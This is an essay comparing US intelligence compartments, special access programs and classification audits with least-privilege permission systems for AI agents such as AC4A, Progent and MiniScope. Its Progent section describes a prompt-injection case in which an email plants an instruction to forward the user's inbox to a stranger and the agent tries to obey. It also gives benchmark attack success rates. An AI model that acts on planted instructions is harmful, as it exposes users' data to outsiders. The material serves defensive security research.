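| Compartments | Documents in each | Compartments the grant must include, if scattered | Restricted documents opened, if scattered | Restricted documents opened, if all in one compartment |
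|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 50 | 2.3 | 116 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.7 | 54 | 20 |
| 40 | 5 | 2.9 | 15 | 5 |

Four compartments that match the work expose about as few documents as ten that ignore it, and each task needs one admission instead of nearly three. Adding compartments helps in both cases. But when the needed documents are scattered, somebody has to know in advance that they are in three different places, and the CIA's analysts had trouble with this. Real tasks fall somewhere between the two columns because no division suits every question people will ask.

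The agencies divided by source, with a compartment for each satellite, to limit what one disloyal member could give away. An enemy who learns how a satellite works can hide from it. If the agencies had put everything about Soviet missiles in one compartment, one member could have betrayed the spy, the satellite and the codebreakers at once.

The two aims are easier to reconcile if a report's content can be separated from its source. *Classification Management*, the 1994 commission's chapter, recommended a "tear line" across a report. Readers who needed to know how the government had obtained the information would see the compartmented text above the line, and those who only had to act on it would get the text below it at the ordinary Secret level. Most reports from human sources already circulated outside compartments because their writers had removed anything that identified the source.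 But the 1977 study quotes an estimate that removing the sensitive parts of a report could take out a quarter to a third of the original information.

A company can do something similar for an agent. An agent that has to explain a rise in salary costs may need only the total for each department, without any names. If the payroll system can supply those totals as a separate document, the agent can do its work without entering the HR compartment.

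### Proposals for a single compartment

The 1975 paper proposed replacing the existing systems with one compartment for truly sensitive sources and methods. The managers of each system would first have to identify its "essential secrets", and everything else would be taken out of the compartments. The Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the CIA and the wider group of intelligence agencies, would approve each use of the compartment and review it every year. The paper also suggested a computerized register of projects and the people admitted to them.

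The 1977 study similarly proposed one uniform compartment, with a full background investigation for everyone who entered. The proposal would have added formal rules on what five groups needed to know: people who collected intelligence, people who processed it, analysts, senior policy makers and other consumers. The markings on each document would have shown which groups should receive it.

The main difficulty, as the study itself notes, is that a single compartment without internal divisions does not settle where sensitive information should go, while one with divisions may only rename the old compartments. The five groups would have served some of the same purposes as the earlier compartments. They might still have been an improvement, because everyone would have used the same five, and an analyst would no longer have needed a separate admission for each satellite.

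The intelligence agencies did not adopt the plan. By the late 1980s they had an estimated 800 compartments, according to the Moynihan Commission.

### How special access programs multiplied

According to the 1994 commission, the growth occurred because officials believed the ordinary system of levels had no way to limit which cleared people got access, even though the rules for Top Secret material required a need to know. As confidence in that system declined during the 1980s, managers moved more and more information into special access programs and intelligence compartments, where they could decide for themselves who got in.

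The CIA's figures from the 1970s suggest that a compartment with useful material attracts members, and that as it grows, people trust it less and managers create smaller compartments inside it. The commission found that many of the Defense Department's more than one hundred programs had numerous compartments and subcompartments of their own. No one has measured the whole cycle, and the commission's account of the first half rests largely on what officials told it. Distrust was probably not the only cause. Many people believed that managers also created programs to speed up procurement and limit oversight.

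Each program manager could set separate security rules, even when programs overlapped. Two military services and the Department of Energy were working on the same technological application. One service made its program Top Secret with special access and guards authorized to use deadly force. The other made its program Secret with special access, which added little more than tight need-to-know, and the Department of Energy used ordinary Secret. The three managers knew of one another's programs but refused to agree on a common standard. A spy would presumably have tried the Department of Energy first, so weaker security at the other two programs could undo the protection that the strictest one was paying for.

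Compartments could cause practical problems. During the 1991 Gulf War, one officer could not get enough intelligence in a form he was allowed to use, so he regularly flew two captains to American bases in Europe. There they had more material released from its compartments and carried back as much paper as they could.

The numbers had fallen by 1997, when the Moynihan Commission counted roughly 300 intelligence compartments and about 150 approved Defense Department programs, down from some 200 in the late 1980s. The commission noted that these figures left out the many subcompartments, which it called "SAPs within SAPs." Merging two compartments but still controlling access to each separately would lower the official count without letting anyone read more. A better sign of progress was that, from 1995, the agencies produced about 95 percent of one major class of satellite imagery at the Secret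 level, where military users could get it. Removing controls from existing material is usually much slower.

In 1994 the Defense Department also set up a committee of senior officials to approve each program before it began and review it every year. By 1997 the Moynihan Commission had heard that the committee's members were too senior to know much about the security measures they were approving. Because formal programs needed high-level approval, some offices avoided review by restricting access to military plans with informal labels such as LIMDIS (limited distribution). People with access might sign nondisclosure agreements and work in separate compartments, as in a formal program, but department officials maintained that a plan was not a "program" and did not need the review.

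### Fifty-eight markings and their successor

The same thing happened, less dramatically, with unclassified information at civilian agencies. In August 1971 a House subcommittee asked agencies which labels they used to withhold unclassified records from the public. The replies, which it examined in hearings in 1972, listed 58 labels. Eleven agencies used "For Official Use Only", nine used "Limited Official Use" and eight used "Official Use Only". The commission planning the bicentenary of the American Revolution used "Administratively confidential". Relyea recounts that many agencies cited no authority for their labels, or nothing stronger than a handbook.

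These labels worked as compartments. A State Department official told the subcommittee that some of them were simply a "mailing device" for routing a document to the right people. But a recipient could not route a document correctly without knowing what the sender's label meant. Twenty-six agencies reported 56 different markings by 2006. At least 13 agencies used "For Official Use Only", and they defined it in at least five different ways.

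The confusion also affected classification. The Moynihan Commission, which found at least 52 such markings in 1997, heard from many officials who worried about how other agencies would handle their unclassified material. Some admitted that they had improperly classified information to make sure it was protected. Managers of special access programs had likewise moved Top Secret documents into a stricter system because they did not trust the looser one.

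President Obama ordered a replacement in November 2010, the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) program. It gives the whole executive branch one set of categories and rules for unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. The oversight office keeps the central registry of categories. GovConWire's *ISOO CUI Registry vs. DOD CUI Registry* explains that the Pentagon's own version covers essentially the same categories and adds details for its own needs.

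Adopting the new categories has taken far longer than defining them. Agencies were supposed to issue their policies by the end of 2020. The Information Security Oversight Office found that only half of 82 departments and agencies had done so by the end of fiscal year 2024. About 51 percent had completed the physical safeguards and 41 percent the safeguards for computer systems. The pandemic caused some of the delay. Then in June 2022 the White House began a review that might have replaced the program, and many agencies slowed down or stopped to wait for the result, but the review produced no new policy.

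The program is still changing. In September, ISOO (2026) issued guidance requiring each agency to name a senior official responsible for CUI and to give every controlled item a date or event that ends its protection. Agencies must also inspect their own programs annually and have a process for people who think a marking is wrong. A second ISOO notice (2026) requires agencies to document every waiver and send it for central review within 30 days of the circumstances that made it necessary. ISOO will list the waivers on its public website. In November, according to ISOO's *Controlled Unclassified Information Office (CUI)* page, the office's director signed another notice on how agencies should report a change in the officials in charge.

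Enforcement outside the government has loosened for now. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 the Defense Department indefinitely paused a plan to require outside assessments of contractors that hold its controlled information, so these contractors will assess themselves.

One of the September rules would suit a company that is changing its own labels. It lets an agency that has many documents with old markings leave those markings in place while the documents stay inside the agency, if re-marking everything would be too burdensome. Anyone who reuses the information must apply the new marking first, so the effort goes into documents that people still use. An agent complicates this plan because it can search thousands of old files in an afternoon.

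### The case for sharing, and three leaks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 9/11 Commission faulted need-to-know because it depends on knowing in advance who will need a piece of information. The commission described cases in which information reached people only through a compartmented channel, and others in which someone asked for information and could not get it. In another, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had information that would have helped identify one of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi, in January 2000. Others could have obtained this information, but nobody asked for it.

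The commission also objected that officials risked punishment for disclosing too much but risked nothing for sharing too little. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy, gave another example in the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy*. American intelligence learned in the 1990s that al Qaeda had plans to hijack aircraft, and reported this to the president but didn't share it widely. He suggested that sharing it more widely might have led to better airport security, though nobody can know whether it would have.

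All these examples rely on hindsight. After an attack, investigators know which reports mattered, but beforehand an analyst would have received them among thousands that did not. The commission's remedy partly addressed this. Agencies would separate a report's content from its sources when they first wrote it, and circulate the content as widely as possible. A reader who needed more could ask for it, and the network would apply its rules to each request and record who had seen what. The commission wanted to control access to the data rather than access to the network.

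The usual reply is to point to the leaks of the following two decades. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables and several hundred thousand military reports from a shared classified network. She gave them to WikiLeaks, a website for leaked documents, which published much of the material in 2010. The State Department had put the cables on that network as part of the effort to share more after 2001. None of the cables was above Secret, and Manning's work in Iraq did not require cables from embassies around the world. Compartments by region would have made the loss much smaller. The State Department responded by disconnecting its cable database from the network, so people with a legitimate use for the cables also lost access.

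This first leak is evidence against only part of the commission's recommendations. The cables were widely available, but the controls that should have applied to each request were weak or missing, and nobody stopped an analyst from copying the cables in bulk.

The other two leaks are harder to blame on a lack of compartments. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the NSA, gave journalists thousands of its documents. Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, posted classified documents in an online chat group, and in 2023 they spread across the internet. Many of the documents in both leaks were Top Secret and had compartment markings, and both men held clearances for compartmented information. Teixeira's superiors had warned him about looking at intelligence he did not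 need for his job.

Snowden and Teixeira had their access largely because they kept the computers running. Counting only the analysts admitted to a compartment, and not the people who administer its files, badly understates its membership. In a company, a search index built from every folder, or an agent whose service account can open every folder, is likewise in effect a member of every compartment.

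### Who creates a compartment, who keeps the list, and when it ends

The person who owns a set of documents should be able to propose a compartment but not create one alone. She sees the harm a leak would do but is little affected when colleagues, or their agents, cannot find what they need. The 1977 study recommended that any new compartment restricting the flow of information to other agencies require the agreement of the Director of Central Intelligence. In a company, someone outside the owner's team could ask what harm the existing labels fail to prevent and which regular tasks would have to cross the new boundary. That person should decide within a day or two. If approval takes months, people will do what the Pentagon's planners did and restrict access under another name. A private folder with its own member list is a compartment even if nobody calls it one, so the rule has to cover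 it.

One register should list every compartment with its owner, its purpose and everyone who can open its contents, including administrators, service accounts and agents. A company whose software checks all access in one place already has most of this information. The register is sensitive, because a compartment named after a planned merger reveals the merger. Staff can see neutral names and a person to contact, while only a few auditors see the full entries. An agent that is refused access needs only the contact, and its user can then decide whether to ask for access.

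Every compartment should have a date or an event at which somebody must justify keeping it, as the CUI rules now require for individual items. If nobody responds, it is safer to let memberships expire and leave the label in place. If the label expired instead, a forgotten email could open a personnel file to the whole company. People who still need access will complain, which gives the owner a reason to review the compartment. If no one complains, the compartment is probably no longer needed.

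Short memberships suit agents better than they suited the CIA's analysts. Software can easily admit an agent to Finance for one question and remove it a minute later. A company can also delete the agent's conversation when the task is over, whereas an analyst who lost access still remembered what she had read. Any notes the agent saved elsewhere will remain, so they need the Finance label too.

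## Dividing an agent's access by tool, resource and task

An agent admitted to the Finance compartment to read one ledger also gets access to the other 49 Finance documents. Giving every document its own compartment would prevent this, but nobody could keep so many member lists up to date. Software can also limit access, because an agent acts only through calls that a program can inspect before running them. Researchers have used this inspection to limit the data a call touches, the arguments it carries, or the permissions available to the agent's whole plan.

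### Limits on the data itself

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to an application's data, whichever tool the agent uses to reach it. Each application's developer arranges its data as a tree, so a calendar might be divided into years, then months, then days. A permission allows one action at one place in the tree and everything beneath it, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month. The actions aren't ranked, so an agent can have permission to create calendar entries without permission to read existing ones, which isn't possible when read and write are levels on a single scale.

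When the agent calls a tool, AC4A holds the call and passes the tool's name and arguments to a function written by the developer, which returns the permissions the call needs. For example, a request for events between 1 and 31 January 2024 needs permission to read January 2024. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has already granted and runs the call only if nothing remains. Otherwise, it refuses the call and shows the user which permission is missing.

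Sharma and Grossman tried this on an agent that books a flight around its user's calendar. The agent started with no permissions, so its first request, for free days in June 2026, failed until the user granted read access to that month. A request for July then failed because the permission covered only June, and an attempt to add an event on 29 June failed because the permission covered only reading. Later the agent could search for flights, but it could not book one until the user allowed that particular booking, and it needed a separate permission to read the credit card. They triggered the forbidden requests by hand, and the test showed that the check works as designed. They give no rates for completed tasks, blocked attacks or added delay, so the test doesn't show how much an agent would get done under these restrictions.

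The scheme's precision depends on the developer's function. A call covering 1 January to 15 February 2026 touches 46 days. A function that lists days requires permission for exactly those 46, while one that rounds up to whole months requires it for 59, so the user has to grant 13 days that the agent doesn't need. If the function requires too little permission, AC4A can't detect this.

AC4A can also control an agent that works through a browser, by covering parts of a web page with dark boxes before the agent sees it. This requires a file that matches elements of the page to places in the tree. Anyone can write such a file, and Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's involvement. But elements that the file doesn't mention stay visible, so a redesign of the page could expose what the file used to hide. Sharma and Grossman consider the need to keep these files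 up to date the system's most significant practical limitation.

Permissions in AC4A also last until somebody removes them. An agent that received write access to a calendar day to move one meeting could use it later to delete another. The system has no simple way to allow purchases under $200, because those purchases would need their own place in the tree.

### Rules on tools and their arguments

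Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built Progent, a system in which each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. A spending limit is easy to write as a rule of this kind. Progent checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, the agent receives a message explaining the refusal and can try something else.

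The right rules depend on the task, so a language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the account's name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to follow it, but the call fails because no rule allows sending email, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

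Proposed changes carry a risk, since the model that proposes them has read the same emails. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls the current rules allow and A(P′) the set the new rules would allow, the change takes effect at once when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A change to the rules needs approval if it would allow even one call that the old rules did not, no matter how many other calls it removes. That approval can come from a person or a setting.

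Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time against the unprotected agent and 1.0 percent of the time with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. With a rival defence that could only allow or remove whole tools, regardless of their arguments, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded. This comparison is some of the best evidence that the finer division justifies the extra work.

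However, the measured results don't quite reflect the guarantee. To simulate a careless user, the experiments approved every expansion automatically, so the solver flagged expansions without stopping any. The low attack rates therefore depended on the rule-writing model, which seldom proposed what the attackers wanted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent's updates to loosen the rules, and the solver prevents that only if someone is willing to refuse expansions. When the researchers fixed the rules at the start, before the agent had read anything an attacker could have written, 2.5 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, none did. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so that person would have had few of them to review.

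The researchers also left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Booking a hotel was part of the task, so no rule based on least privilege would have caught these attacks. The researchers don't report how much delay Progent adds, although it consults a model before and during the task.

### Permissions chosen for a plan

When a company doesn't control the services its agents use, it has to work with the permissions those services offer. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize an application to act on her account with another service without sharing her password. OAuth divides access into scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar. Each scope allows a fixed list of methods, the operations a service makes available to other software.

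*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses scopes to fit a plan that the agent submits first, listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope finds the set of scopes that covers every call in the plan while opening the fewest methods in total, and asks the user for any she has not yet granted. It then checks each call as the agent makes it, and attaches the user's real credentials itself so that the agent never holds them. If an email leads the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the new plan needs a broader scope and the user gets another request.

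Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the least permissive combination, because some methods are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer program, a standard kind of optimization problem, and the problems are small enough to solve quickly. In tests on synthetic requests to ten real applications, it added 1 to 6 percent to the running time.

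Zhu and colleagues also used the method to audit the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. They found six that asked for more than their tools required:

| Connector | Methods opened by the scopes it requested | Methods opened by the minimal scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
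| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were advertised with read-only features, but their scopes also permitted changing and deleting emails and events. The companies may have changed the connectors since.

The MiniScope evaluation measures excess permissions, delay and the number of prompts, but not completed tasks or blocked attacks. MiniScope also cannot prevent an agent from misusing a scope it properly holds. For example, permission to send a Slack message typically lets the agent message anyone in the workspace.

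MiniScope also measures access roughly, by adding up the number of methods each scope opens. Suppose a plan needs either one broad scope that opens ten methods or two narrower scopes inside it that open six each, with four in common. The two narrower scopes together open only eight methods, but MiniScope adds six and six to get 12, so it chooses the broad scope. Counting methods also ignores whose data they reach. Google has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events on calendars the user owns. MiniScope treats these scopes as equivalent because they open the same methods, though few users would consider them equivalent.

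### An exact grant can still be excessive

MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given. If the agent in Zhou and Zhang's report example submits the plan that uses the outside service, MiniScope works out exactly the permissions that plan needs, and the user may approve a disclosure that the report did not require.

Zhou and Zhang would have the agent compare plans before anyone calculates permissions. Let G be the permissions the agent already has, and A(π) the permissions that plan π needs. Among the plans that would produce a good enough result, the agent should look first for one with

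A(π) ⊆ G.

If an agent's permissions allow several ways to do a task, it can compare how much data each would read and disclose, what it would cost, and how much of the user's time it would take. If they allow none, the agent can ask for a specific extra permission, offer a more modest result, or ask the user what she meant. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) similarly treats privilege as something an agent weighs while planning, as well as a check when it acts.

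This is difficult because somebody has to decide what counts as good enough, and an agent may have to look at some documents before it can tell which plans would work. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting limited access for exploration and requiring a separate request for anything further. It may also be unclear which of two adequate plans needs less access. One might involve reading individual salaries on the company's machines, and the other sending departmental totals to a contractor. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so Zhou and Zhang would present both plans with their tradeoffs.

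The same difficulty can arise when choosing permissions for a single plan. MiniScope's solver returns one minimum set of permissions, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether that set is the only one. The paper also describes ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that builds its scenarios from five levels of privilege. Its human reviewers discarded cases where it was unclear which option carried more privilege. This keeps the scoring simple, but a deployed agent may still encounter such cases.

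For some tasks, a company can test whether a permission is necessary. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding agent once with all the permissions requested in its instructions, then again with one permission removed, and puts both results through the same functional tests. The agent may find another way to do the task when it is refused a permission. If its code still passes, the task did not require that permission, even if the agent's first plan did. Testing ten permissions this way takes 11 runs, and the method works only for tasks whose results can be checked automatically.

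### Who writes the rules

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that no developer can do this for an agent. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no other access to GitLab or the browser. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The permissions have to change, and by now the agent has read a page that outsiders may have written on. Starting afresh would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

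Although an administrator could hardly have written a rule for issue 745 in advance, rules that apply to every task can be more effective than the GitLab example suggests. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent, tool and database fixed labels and uses written policies to restrict the paths information can take between them. In the paper's tests, the system stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, which puts each application in its own compartment, completed up to 34 percent fewer tasks and raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of cases where a task needed several tools. Fixed rules seem to interfere less with an agent's work when they control movement between compartments than when they seal the compartments off.

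Users know better than administrators what they want from a particular task, but few want to approve every call, and people who see many prompts may stop reading them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked people which data they would let an agent share, then trained a model to predict their choices. Participants' choices depended on the context of the communication, but within a context each person was fairly consistent and tended to agree with the others. The model predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly, and 94.4 percent of those it was confident about. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, it was correct 66.9 percent of the time, and one to four examples improved that by 10.8 percent.

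The model gets about 15 percent of decisions wrong, but only about 6 percent of those it predicts with confidence. A company could automate the confident predictions and ask the user about the rest. But the model predicts what a user would allow, which may be more than the task needs. If a user habitually shares her calendar, the model will predict that she approves of sharing it with an agent that is only checking her expenses.

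Language models can also write the permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes AuthBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can infer which permissions a task needs before the agent starts work. Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler version of this skill by giving five models a finished plan and a full list of which scopes open which methods, then asking for the minimal set of scopes. The three commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched MiniScope's answer 70 to 83 percent of the time, and the two open models matched it 20 to 34 percent of the time.

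The commercial models mostly erred by granting too much access. For tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5's permissions opened 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's on average, and the weakest model's opened 2.19 times as many. The models did well when each method belonged to one scope and worse when scopes overlapped or nested. The test treated MiniScope's answer as the correct one, so a model that chose two narrow scopes in the earlier illustration would have been marked wrong even though it opened fewer methods. This scoring can't explain why the models opened more methods on average, but it makes the match rates harder to interpret. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

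A model that is mediocre at finding minimal permissions can still be good at stopping attacks. In the Progent experiments, GPT-4o's first draft of the rules stopped most attacks. The rules only had to block the particular call the attacker wanted, which a grant can do even if it is much too broad, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the grants were narrow.

Some designs set a coarse ceiling on an agent's access and apply finer rules within it. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a ceiling for each role, a classifier that narrows access to fit the task, and a list of combinations that company policy prohibits. Progent similarly lets an organization set permanent rules that task-specific rules cannot override. The ceiling is coarse enough for an administrator to write and check, and a mistake in the finer rules can expose only what the ceiling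 allows.

### From "send this summary to Alice" to "may send mail"

A correct rule can go unenforced when the service that has to apply it uses permissions too coarse to express it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent told to send one summary to Alice. The agent's software records the permitted content and recipient, then requests a credential from the mail service, whose nearest equivalent is a general permission to send mail. The service checks only that the credential is genuine before sending a message, so it would also send Bob a message with different content.

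Every component in this chain followed its own rules, but the restriction was lost because the mail service had no way to express it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces the problem to the design of scopes, which cover a kind of operation, such as initiating a transfer, rather than the particular transfer a task requires. Government markings avoid some of this loss because the label stays on the document, where a reader in another agency can see it, whereas a scope is attached to a credential and contains no information about the document or its recipient.

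Zhou and Zhang state what a faithful translation would have to satisfy:

effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy allows.

Controls that block too much meet this condition but prevent some useful work, while controls that allow one message to Bob fail it. Checking the condition requires a description of what each tool can do, including what data it sends and who receives it. These descriptions go out of date. For example, a tool may begin forwarding its input to an outside company while keeping the same name and arguments, and a rule based only on those would still allow the call.

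A company can still restrict an email's recipient and content by checking them itself before the call goes to the mail service. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software frameworks for building agents and found that they limit which tools an agent can see but don't, by default, authorize each call. *Beyond OAuth* presents an alternative, PAuth, which derives permissions for specific operations from the user's request. In the paper's own tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that requests can be ambiguous, and that someone could manipulate a prompt to request more than the user intended.

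In the survey that Wei and Xiong cite, 40.55 percent of tool servers, or about 3,230, exposed tools without authentication. A server that doesn't identify its callers can't apply rules about what each one may do. The researchers also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each, and 325 flaws in all. Nine of these received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A company's own checks still limit its agents when they use a server without authentication, but they don't restrict anyone else who finds it.

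### Current guidance

Microsoft's guidance, published in July 2026, gives the most specific official or vendor advice on how finely to divide access. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and building roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as summarizing labelled documents or creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams or the organization chart. Each role should limit which resources the agent can reach, which data it can use within them and which operations it can perform. Reading and writing should go to separate roles or tools, and deleting, exporting or changing privileges should need further approval. Extra access should expire when the work is finished. Every service should check permissions on each call rather than assume the agent's software has already done so.

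Government bodies have said less about granularity. Wei and Xiong report that a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on identity and authorization for AI agents. They also cite an NSA report that identifies authentication and authorization as gaps in the Model Context Protocol, but they cite no rule from either agency about how narrow a permission should be. The protocol's documentation recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. That advice helps less when a task has several minimal sets of scopes to start from.

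Small roles also have to be safe in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that can access email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look harmless to the person who approves it, but together they let the agent link information and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole. Microsoft advises companies to analyse each agent's combined permissions and to approve them again whenever its work changes materially. It also describes how permissions tend to grow. A team gives an agent a broad reading role because that is quick, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and adds write access without redesigning the role.

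## Assigning the labels, and how often they are wrong

All of these limits depend on labels. An application can keep an agent out of HR documents only if somebody has labelled them HR, and a rule against deleting records fails if the company's list of tools describes a deletion tool as one that "manages" files. American inspectors have checked the labels on classified documents for decades, and in several well-known reviews they found mistakes on well over half of the documents they checked. Most of those mistakes did not put a document at the wrong level, so the figures are a poor measure of how often officials misjudge sensitivity.

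### Errors of form and errors of judgement

A Secret report has an error of form if it lacks a declassification date or doesn't name the guide its author followed. Anyone who knows the rules can spot this without understanding the subject. A report has an error of judgement if it is marked Secret but would do no harm if published, even if its other markings are correct. To find that error, an inspector has to work out what the report reveals and who could use it.

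Errors of form are much easier to find, and they make up most of the errors the inspectors count. Some are trivial, but a missing source line can stop a later official from checking whether the level was justified.

Missing labels matter more when software does the checking. A person who picks up an unmarked personnel file can usually tell what it is, but an application that looks only at labels has to fall back on a default. If the default is Public, every agent can open the file, and if it is Restricted in every compartment, hardly any agent can.

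### How officials assign a label

Only designated officials may make original classification decisions. The Defense Department Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) lists the six steps they are supposed to follow. The official first confirms that the government owns, produced or controls the information. She then checks that it falls under one of the order's eight subjects, that nobody has already classified it, and that she isn't classifying it for a forbidden reason, such as hiding a mistake. Next she decides whether disclosure could damage national security. If it could, she sets the level according to how severe the damage would be. She sets a date or event for declassification, within ten years if she can and normally within 25. Finally, she tells others her decision, preferably through a classification guide, which lists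 items of information on a subject with the level and duration for each.

Everyone else classifies derivatively. An officer writing about a radar's range copies the level from a guide or an earlier report instead of estimating the damage herself. She names that source so that others can trace the level back to the original decision.

Almost all classification is derivative. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2009 Report to the President*, agencies made 183,224 original decisions that year and nearly 54.7 million derivative ones, or about 300 for each original decision. Officials sometimes confuse the two. The DOJ Inspector General (2013) found a persistent misunderstanding of classification procedures in the Justice Department. The department reported 4,455 original decisions in fiscal year 2013 and none in 2015, and a follow-up by the Inspector General attributed the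 high earlier count mainly to staff who mistook derivative decisions for original ones.

A company that labels documents for agents will probably divide the work in a similar way. In the invented office, somebody with authority writes a rule that payroll files are (Restricted, {HR}), and staff and software apply it to particular files. If the rule is wrong, following it gives every payroll file the wrong label.

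### What the best-known audits counted

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 111 recently classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) reports in its summary that 83 percent had at least one marking error, though the main text counts one more document and gives 84 percent. Forty-two percent left out details of their sources, such as names and dates, and 25 percent had improper declassification instructions.

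The auditors also questioned the classification decision itself in 29 documents, or 26 percent. Most often they doubted that everything marked as classified met the criteria. Ten documents seemed to treat similar information inconsistently, and in five the stated reason for classifying did not seem to match the content.

GAO asked the five offices to respond to its auditors' doubts, since a doubt doesn't prove an error. Three offices responded, covering 17 documents. In 13 of these, the auditors had questioned the need to classify everything marked Confidential or Secret. The offices agreed that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth document should drop from Secret to Confidential, and they gave no opinion on three others. The other two offices did not respond about the remaining 12 documents. The offices conceded at least six errors of judgement, about 5 percent of the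 sample. The real number may well be higher, since the offices were reviewing their own work. GAO did not choose the documents at random, so neither figure describes the whole department.

The oversight office's 2009 review was much larger, with 1,565 documents from 15 agencies that classified heavily. Its analysts found discrepancies in 1,019 of them, which is the source of the often-quoted 65 percent error rate. They also called the classification of 35 percent "questionable", mostly because the documents didn't show where it came from, though the level may still have been correct. Eighteen percent had no line identifying the classifier or the source, and another 14 percent drew on several sources and didn't list them. The analysts found over-classification in only 3 percent.

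The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, cited the 65 percent in an article about excessive secrecy. The figure supports the article's narrower point that many people who classify derivatively don't know the procedures, but it is weak evidence that they classify too much.

The 70 percent figure comes from the Defense Department's 2013 evaluation, in which inspectors reviewed 220 documents and found discrepancies in that share of them. More than half had faults in the block that records who classified the document and on what authority, and some still cited the previous executive order. Every email in the sample had an error. The inspectors judged 23 documents, about 10 percent, to be misclassified or over-classified. In one case, a template automatically marked a report Secret although it contained "nothing significant to report."

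| Review | Documents | Any discrepancy | Errors of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 | 111 | 83% | 26% questioned, at least 5% conceded |
| Information Security Oversight Office, 2009 | 1,565 | 65% | 3% over-classified |
| DoD Inspector General, 2013 | 220 | 70% | about 10% misclassified or over-classified |

### Why nobody knows the rate of over-classification

Even the last column doesn't give a rate of over-classification. The 10 percent includes documents that were misclassified in other ways, and the inspectors described only "a few instances" as over-classification. National policy did not define the term, so they borrowed a definition under which a document is over-classified if it fails one of the standards for being classified at all. A document marked Top Secret that should be marked Secret might not count.

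In the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, Steven Aftergood argues that the Defense Department's inspectors examined how officials classify but largely ignored what they classify and why. An audit of the Department of Homeland Security had the same limitation. It found errors in 59 of 372 documents but identified no cases of over-classification. The Federation's *IG Says Homeland Security Secrecy Program is in Good Shape* points out that the audit did not consider that information could meet the order's standards and still be over-classified.

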